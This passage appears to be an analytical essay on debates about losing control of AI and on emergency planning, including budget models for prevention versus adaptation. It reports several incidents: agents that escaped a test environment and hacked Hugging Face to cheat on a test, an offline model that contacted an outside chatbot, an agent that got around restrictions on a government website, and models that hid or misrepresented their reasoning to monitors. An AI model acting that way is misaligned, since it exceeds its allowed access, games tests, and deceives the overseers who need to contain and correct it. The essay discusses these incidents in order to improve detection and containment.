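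In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in TIME that there was about a 50% chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). He chose this rough figure because experts still disagree about several fundamental questions, and he expects them to go on disagreeing until it is too late to change course. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants AI development to pause now.

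Irving's essay is also a conditional warning, and his argument counts against declaring control lost too early. To declare it lost, someone would have to be sure of answers that Irving thinks nobody has yet. His estimate may be less discouraging than Yudkowsky's, since effort makes the most difference when the odds are close to even.

According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, and it calls for that delay so that the world is ready. The group is fatalistic about the technology's arrival, but it has not declared that control is lost, because it does not consider catastrophe unavoidable.

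By November 2026, some people thought they had only months left to act. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expected superintelligence by about early 2028 if nobody slowed AI development. If the leading company failed to align its systems, he thought avoiding catastrophe might well require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that most nontechnical people in AI safety were working on plans that would produce results too late. He advised them to lobby AI companies or the California government instead, or the federal government if there was an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

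Jurkovic was telling people to give up on slow plans, not on preventing catastrophe. He also wanted some researchers to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence came soon anyway. His advice fits the method of weighing possible worlds, but it could do harm if he is wrong about the date. Suppose a group drops a five-year project to train government inspectors and spends 2027 lobbying for a pause. If the lobbying fails and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2033, the inspectors it never trained would have been useful.

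The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is closer to declaring loss. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he suggests that safety research might raise the odds of success from 1% to perhaps 2%. That is one bit of progress in Yudkowsky's terms, and Yampolskiy thinks it may be better than nothing. The article starts from the same pessimism but demands an immediate global pause.

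### When predictions keep slipping

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, proposes that the community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did when the post appeared. It compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell an investment if its price falls to a set level. The post is neither a declaration of loss nor a warning, and its writer supported the campaigns then under way, including the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

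The writer thinks people worried about AI have been trying to frighten others into action for about two decades. That strategy makes sense in a burning house, but not in one sinking into quicksand over decades, because people can't stay frightened that long without wearing themselves out. The writer blames it for burnout and for a habit of thinking that the end justifies the means.

The post's writer also anticipates that if the disaster in *AI 2027* doesn't happen on schedule, believers could excuse the failed prediction by calling the scenario a self-defeating prophecy that prevented the disaster by going viral. That might be true, but people could say the same after every failed prediction. The writer therefore asks believers to work out beforehand how they would tell a successful warning from a mistaken one.

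This is good advice, but 2028 is a poor date for the test. One reader replied that most people he knew who expected advanced AI fairly soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that it arrives before 2028, 60% that it arrives between 2028 and 2037, and 20% that it comes later or never. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the chance that it arrives by 2037 falls only from 80% to 75%, which gives this person almost no reason to relax.

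Much has also changed since mid-2025. Jurkovic concluded in November 2026 that AI's ability to do AI research was advancing faster than in *AI 2027*. If that continues, the conditions for chilling out won't be met, but the underlying suggestion is still useful. Anyone who says there are 12 months left should say now what they will conclude if month 13 looks much like month 12.

### Inside the AI companies

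For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them.

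Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Both groups think people can still avoid the danger, so neither is declaring that control is lost. "We can't safely release this model" is a claim about one system and one decision, and the company can respond by not releasing it.

Kokotajlo's example of a confined superhuman system suggests that keeping the strongest models inside the companies may not restore control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

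Both companies said they could still choose to be careful. Several employees doubted that their executives would, and feared they would put profits first. Mills's sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many employees "many" refers to, or whether the most worried were the most willing to talk to a journalist.

### "Doom trolling"

The computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes AI companies for warning that their own products could cause a catastrophe while continuing to build them. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI version "doom trolling". If the companies believe their warnings, he argues, they should stop immediately and do everything they can to stop their rivals. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people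 to make money. He wants them to stop posing as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology".

Newport is right that inevitability is a convenient belief for someone who sells AI. If superintelligence is coming whatever any company does, no company seems at fault for building it. This is a version of the idle argument, and Chrysippus's reply applies here too. Superintelligence may arrive because these companies are building it.

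But Newport leaves out the possibility that a company sincerely believes both that AI is dangerous and that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone more reckless. In the example of the two developers, holding back alone has the lowest payoff. Such a company should still support rules that would bind both it and its rivals, which is close to Newport's demand that it try to stop the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has at least asked for such rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development listed five things that legislation needs to include. Whether Anthropic would support a strict law that cost it money is a better test of its sincerity than an essay.

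One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew about the dangers of their products in the 1970s and hid them. Newport wants AI companies to explain the benefits of their tools and affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. A company with alarming test results could follow that advice by keeping quiet about them, which would be worse for the public than a frightening report.

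The criticism also doesn't apply in the same way to MIRI, ControlAI or Irving's essay, since their case is against building superintelligence. The science writer Philip Ball makes a broader accusation in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry spreads the story but didn't invent it. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans.

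Other critics accept some of the danger but worry more about people. Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he is more concerned that some humans will use AI to oppress and kill others. The software developer Armin Ronacher agrees with many of Amodei's concerns but strongly opposes his conclusions. Ronacher (2026) argues in *P(doom)* that people can still turn off today's systems once they find them, though he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may not know what all their systems are doing.

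Talk of losing control can also backfire on AI companies, so it is risky if they mean it only as marketing. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that if AI leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he proposed an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

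### The surge of September 2026

Five days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows the post with 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

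Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Ronacher notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said they wanted to pace development.

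Some of the action came before the alarm, so the alarm cannot explain all of it. Sanders had made his proposal before Coxon posted anything, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The summer's hacking incidents may have prompted the letter, the resignation and the politicians' interest.

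The public was also more willing to listen. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were hardly a political issue when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI in 2023. By the time Coxon resigned, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. People who already disliked AI companies for these reasons may have welcomed another reason to distrust them.

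Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim. The political analyst Ian Bremmer questioned how Coxon could be so certain after what he described as six weeks in the job.

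Most of that audience did very little. The post had 164,000 reposts, about one for every 1,000 views, while Sharma's warning in February had one for every 200. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different lengths of time, but the larger audience was clearly not more committed. Attendance at PauseAI's London protests more than tripled between February and November but was still tiny compared with the post's 169 million views.

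September 2026 offers some evidence that a warning can start a political conversation when recent events make it believable. It offers almost no evidence about what happens when people declare that control is already lost, because Coxon accused the companies of gambling, and people can still stop a gamble before it is lost. In early December, Amodei was still explaining what a law should contain.

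### What the public record leaves out

The pessimists quoted here disagree about the odds, the deadline and the remedy, but nearly all say that something can still be done. When they say it is too late, they usually mean too late for a particular method, such as technical research or slow policy work. As they have lost faith in milder measures, they have demanded more drastic ones. In late November 2026, even Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI risk every week, gave thanks in *AI #196* that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".

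More people may believe that control over AI is lost than say so publicly, because people who believe it have little reason to write articles. Suppose 30 of 100 pessimists think it is too late and three of them say so publicly, while half of the other 70 publish warnings. Only about 8% of the public statements would then be declarations of loss, even though 30% of the pessimists believe control is lost. Journalists and campaign groups may widen this gap by choosing speakers who have a demand to make.

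Speeches also can't show what listeners did next. MIRI's change of strategy may have discouraged some researchers and persuaded some politicians, but neither effect would appear in its own posts.

Almost all of these demands also aim at prevention, through a pause, a treaty, a ban or an off-switch. Hardly anyone asks governments to prepare for the possibility that prevention fails. If one of these campaigners concluded that the point of no return had passed, they could announce it but would have no demand ready to go with it.

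## Plans for a world in which oversight of AI has partly failed

Since 2024, several research groups have been planning for the possibility that prevention fails. Most of these plans suit a partial loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop some AI systems but still control others. Events in the second half of 2026 tested these plans, because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly did things that OpenAI had not intended and did not stop in time.

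### Losing control of some systems and not others

Control can fail in one system, company, network or sector and hold everywhere else. One developer may lose track of what its agents are doing while its rivals still monitor theirs. If a hostile AI system spreads through a telephone network, the engineers who run the water supply may still be able to switch off every AI system they use.

Someone who says at that point that all is lost overlooks the water supply. Its engineers still have something worth protecting, and the people trying to win back the telephone network will need water in the meantime. But someone who works only on prevention has nothing to offer the telephone company or its customers.

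A plan that relies only on prevention also has to succeed every time. Suppose 20 companies each have a 3% chance per year of losing control of an AI system, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, and over five years it is about 95%. The chance that all 20 do so in the same year is practically zero. The real chances are unknown, and the failures may not be independent. If all 20 companies use the same model, one flaw could affect them all, and a system that escapes from one company might break into the others unless something stops it.

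*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades such losses by how severe the harm is and how long it persists. Below the bounded and strict losses of control described earlier, it adds a third grade, deviation, for unwanted behaviour that does limited harm. The coding system that wiped a company's database would probably count as a deviation. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes five warning levels for loss of control. The first, Level 0, which the world had left by July 2026 at the latest, means that nobody has seen any sign of loss of control in research, testing or everyday use.

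### What an emergency plan would do

A 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, divides the response to an incident into detection, escalation and containment.

Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and a list of criteria for detecting it, so that an engineer who sees a model copying itself to another computer knows that this qualifies. They also want governments to keep track of large computing resources. At the time they wrote, detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. Anyone can modify an openly released model, possibly without anyone monitoring them.

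Next, somebody has to decide that the incident is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for that decision, and AI companies' published safety frameworks handled it differently. The researchers recommend that developers write down who decides what and rehearse it regularly. An engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning shouldn't have to work out whether she is allowed to stop a training run that costs millions of dollars. Governments should consider making companies report incidents, and should protect employees who report them when the company doesn't.

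The last step is to contain the system with measures that developers have prepared in advance and can adapt quickly. Firewalls and other ordinary security tools are essential but may not be enough. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has already gained control of significant resources. A delay in the first step can therefore make containment impossible.

Planners in other fields have long prepared for emergencies without knowing when they will come or what form they will take. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, including loss of control, borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning for this reason. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security think tank, also concludes that uncertainty about AI calls for well-informed policymakers who can adapt and respond quickly. China's national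 emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to work out how to respond to such incidents, even if nobody knows yet.

### Limiting what a failure can reach

Stix and colleagues concentrate on what people can do before an emergency. They recommend controlling where people use an AI system, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A hospital, for example, might use AI to plan its operating schedule but not to run its ventilators. The scheduling system would have no connection to the pharmacy or the internet, and it would need a nurse's approval before making any changes. If the system then malfunctioned or turned out to have goals of its own, the result would be a bad schedule that the hospital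 could fix.

The hospital can set these limits today, without understanding how the model works. But each one makes the system less useful, and a hospital short of nurses will be tempted to drop the approval step. Stix and colleagues expect society to drift towards what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have the means to cause a severe loss of control and only need a trigger, such as a malfunction. Their playbook also covers what to do then. For as long as the vulnerability lasts, people would have to use strict deployment rules, constant monitoring and emergency plans to keep any trigger from taking effect.

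That would be an uncomfortable way to live, but it isn't hopeless, and people have lived with nuclear weapons on similar terms for decades.

If people can't regain control of AI after losing it, all the useful work has to be done beforehand. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, to reduce the number of places where an AI system could attack.

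### Adapting to AI that is already everywhere

The broader idea that society should adapt to advanced AI owes a lot to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi and colleagues. They argued that as more developers became able to build AI systems, governments would find it harder to control which systems exist and who has them. They therefore proposed reducing the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread.

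Bernardi and colleagues sort responses to AI harms into avoidance, defence and remedy. One of their examples is losing control to AI systems that make decisions for people. Suppose a government uses AI to decide who receives welfare payments, and officials gradually lose the ability to correct it. To avoid the problem, parliament could forbid the government from handing over such decisions unless a named official can overrule them. As a defence, a separate office could check a sample of decisions by hand and freeze any sudden change in payments. The remedy might be a paper list of recipients and enough cash for two months of flat-rate payments, so that nobody goes hungry while officials replace the system. The government would then look for the next weak point and repeat the process.

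Some people who have since taken up this idea don't expect a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. They favour resilience because it is useful whether or not the worst predictions are right. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation to work on resilience and related questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning every model or keeping the dangerous ones out of circulation.

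Officials who want their country to win the AI race also have a reason to plan for failures of oversight. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life. A country's benefit from AI would then depend partly on how well it copes with them. Because preparing for incidents doesn't require anyone to slow down, it is easier to win support for than a pause, but less useful for preventing the worst outcomes.

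Pessimists and their critics can therefore both support adaptation without declaring that control is lost. Pessimists can support it because prevention may fail, while Kapoor and colleagues support it because they think pessimists underestimate how much institutions matter.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its usual safeguards switched off. The model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test (Willison, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026). People at first thought one or two agents were responsible, but METR, an independent research institute, later found that roughly 700 had taken part over six days. About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner,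 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by AI agents but didn't know whose model was behind them. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own and that it was helping with the clean-up. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware its agents were hacking Hugging Face. "Aware" is ambiguous here, because a company's monitoring software may detect something before any employee understands it.

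OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company initially treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Closing the gap the agents got through may therefore not be enough, because agents that will still do anything to pass a test may look for another one.

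OpenAI announced its first changes on 18 August. It tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The break-in was part of the reason, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

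### The pause in September

The changes weren't enough. On 20 September another research model, which was supposed to be offline, contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

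OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, the company's most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a model must pass a review before staff can use it. In late September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run of this kind.

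It also built a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how this system connects all the jobs in which the company's research models produce output, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself breaks down, the models stop too. This is the right design, because a fault then interrupts research instead of leaving models running that nobody can stop.

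The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene. In September, the alert and the acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes. If the person who acknowledged the alert had decided at once to stop the run, Control Room would have cut the total from about 2 hours 48 minutes to about 19 minutes. A faster switch would hardly reduce that further, because nearly all of the remaining time would have been spent noticing the problem. Faster detection would help, as would a rule that lets the person on duty stop a run without asking anyone.

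Control Room also covers only OpenAI's own research jobs. It couldn't stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers, or a rival's model.

### How the plans held up

The three steps in the RAND study fit these events well. In July the attack went on for days, and Hugging Face had to tell the public before OpenAI did. In September detection was quick, but containment failed. TechSpot reports that in a third incident, in June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. But a government can't protect its other websites against an incident it doesn't know about, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting.

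All of this counts against relying on prevention alone, since a leading company with every reason to keep its agents contained failed to do so more than once. It also counts against the claim that everything was already lost by the summer of 2026. The partial loss of oversight turned out to be recoverable, because Hugging Face could still find the intruders and OpenAI could still stop its own computers for eleven days.

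The situation may have been recoverable because the agents were trying to pass a test and weren't trying very hard to avoid being stopped. The same plans would be much harder to carry out against an AI system that expected people to shut it down and was capable enough to prepare for that.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a government has $100 million to divide between prevention and adaptation. The formula for the wager argument compared single projects, so it always favored one of them. But the government can fund both, and usually should, because the first million dollars spent on either tends to achieve more than the fiftieth.

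A simple way to represent this is to let the benefit grow with the logarithm of the money, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Let x be the spending on prevention in millions of dollars. The government then wants the largest possible value of

a × ln(x) + b × ln(100 − x)

where a and b are the weights of prevention and adaptation. Each weight is the probability that the work will be needed multiplied by the value at stake.

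Suppose a government has $100 million to divide between prevention and adaptation, and there is a 30% chance that the world is recoverable. If the value at stake in that case is 1, its expected value is 0.3. In the other 70% of cases, control is lost and adaptation can save only a seventh as much, for an expected value of 0.7 × 1/7, or 0.1. If the government spends x million dollars on prevention and the rest on adaptation, an extra million adds roughly 0.3/x when spent on prevention and 0.1/(100 − x) when spent on adaptation. The best split makes these equal, which gives x = 75, so $75 million should go to prevention and $25 million to adaptation. At that point another million adds about 0.004 either way.

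The government in this example thinks control is probably lost but still spends three-quarters of its money on prevention. The table shows how the split changes with its estimate of the chance that control is lost.

| Chance that the world is recoverable | Weight of prevention | Weight of adaptation | Best split ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 100 and 0 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75 and 25 |
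| 10% | 0.1 | 0.13 | 44 and 56 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.14 | 0 and 100 |

The budget goes to an extreme only when people are certain. A declaration of loss that lowered the estimate from 30% to 10% would justify moving $31 million, and one that people took literally would justify moving all $75 million. The first row is just as extreme, since it describes officials who are sure that nothing is lost yet and that prevention will work if they pay for it.

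Logarithms exaggerate this a little, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula always assigns some money to any work with a weight above zero. Replacing ln(x) with ln(1 + x), and doing the same for adaptation, removes the problem. The best split is then $75.5 million and $24.5 million, and it makes sense to spend everything on one kind of work only if its weight is at least 101 times the other's.

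A more serious weakness is that some work achieves nothing until it is nearly complete. Half the inspectors needed to verify a treaty may be no better than none. If $75 million won't pay for a working inspection system and $90 million will, the government should spend the $90 million or choose a different project. The example is a reason to fund both kinds of work, but it doesn't show that 75 to 25 is the right split for AI, because nobody knows the weights.

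### Is adaptation useless against superintelligence?

Many pessimists would give adaptation almost no weight. They argue that if a superintelligent system acts to eliminate people, it will get around stored food and backup generators as easily as it got around its developers. They are right by definition about any loss of control that is certain to end in extinction.

Kapoor and colleagues reject this argument's assumption that superintelligence would be all-powerful. They note that AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption. The executives expect AI to remove every obstacle to progress, and the critics every obstacle to catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers new drugs. An AI system trying to seize power would presumably face delays too, since it would need factories, electricity and people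 willing to work for it.

A pessimist can answer that regulators impose most of the delay in a clinical trial and that a hostile system wouldn't apply for approval. This is a good reply, and it narrows the disagreement to physical obstacles and to how far AI could persuade or pay people to remove them. The incidents of 2026 don't settle the remaining disagreement, because none of the agents was superintelligent.

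Even if the objection is correct about superintelligence, weaker systems can also do a great deal of damage, whether they escape oversight or a company or government misuses them. Slowing an attack may also help. If separate passwords and offline controls delay a hostile system by a week, people have a week to find it and shut it down, and RAND's containment measures could still work during that time. Adaptation deserves some of the money if it helps with even some of the ways control could be lost.

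### Is it false comfort?

The other objection is that emergency plans make people feel safer than they are. The good outcome of the July attack on Hugging Face could encourage this, since Hugging Face recovered and OpenAI published a long report. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

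Given the climate experiments described earlier, the risk that an emergency plan will encourage carelessness is less of a worry with the general public than with AI companies. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing an incident that costs $10 billion, an average of $200 million a year. A good emergency plan that halves the damage lowers the average to $100 million. But if the plan makes the developer confident enough to take more risks, and the chance of an incident rises to 5%, the average becomes $250 million, which is $50 million more than without the plan.

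Regulators could guard against this by refusing to accept an emergency plan as grounds for relaxing any other safety requirement. They could also insist on seeing the plan work. OpenAI had an automatic stop on paper in September. Untested plans are the most likely to give false comfort, and the RAND study acknowledges that containment may fail.

Having no plan can also be a false comfort, if officials avoid preparing for a loss of control because doing so would mean admitting that one could happen.

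### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures help with both prevention and adaptation. At the best split in the budget example, another million dollars does as much good in prevention as in adaptation. A measure that helps with both is therefore a better use of that money than specialised work on either, as long as it is more than half as effective at each job as the specialised work.

Compulsory incident reporting probably passes this test. If Australia had heard in June about the agent on its Medicare website, it could have checked its other systems for damage, and regulators elsewhere could have asked OpenAI harder questions before July. Keeping hospitals, water companies and power stations able to run without AI also serves both aims, for the same reason as the stores of food and medicine Gruetzemacher recommends. To do this, a government first needs to list the essential services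 that depend on AI and how long each could run without it.

Limits on what an AI system can reach also serve both aims, because they make an escape less likely and reduce the damage an escaped system could do. Other measures serve mostly one. A treaty banning superintelligence would be of little use after someone had broken it, and a stockpile of seeds does almost nothing to keep an AI system under control.

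Rehearsals may be the cheapest measure. A company can practise stopping its models, and a city can practise running its water supply by hand for a day. Either exercise costs far less than a real emergency. OpenAI might have discovered that its automatic stop didn't work if it had held a drill in early September.
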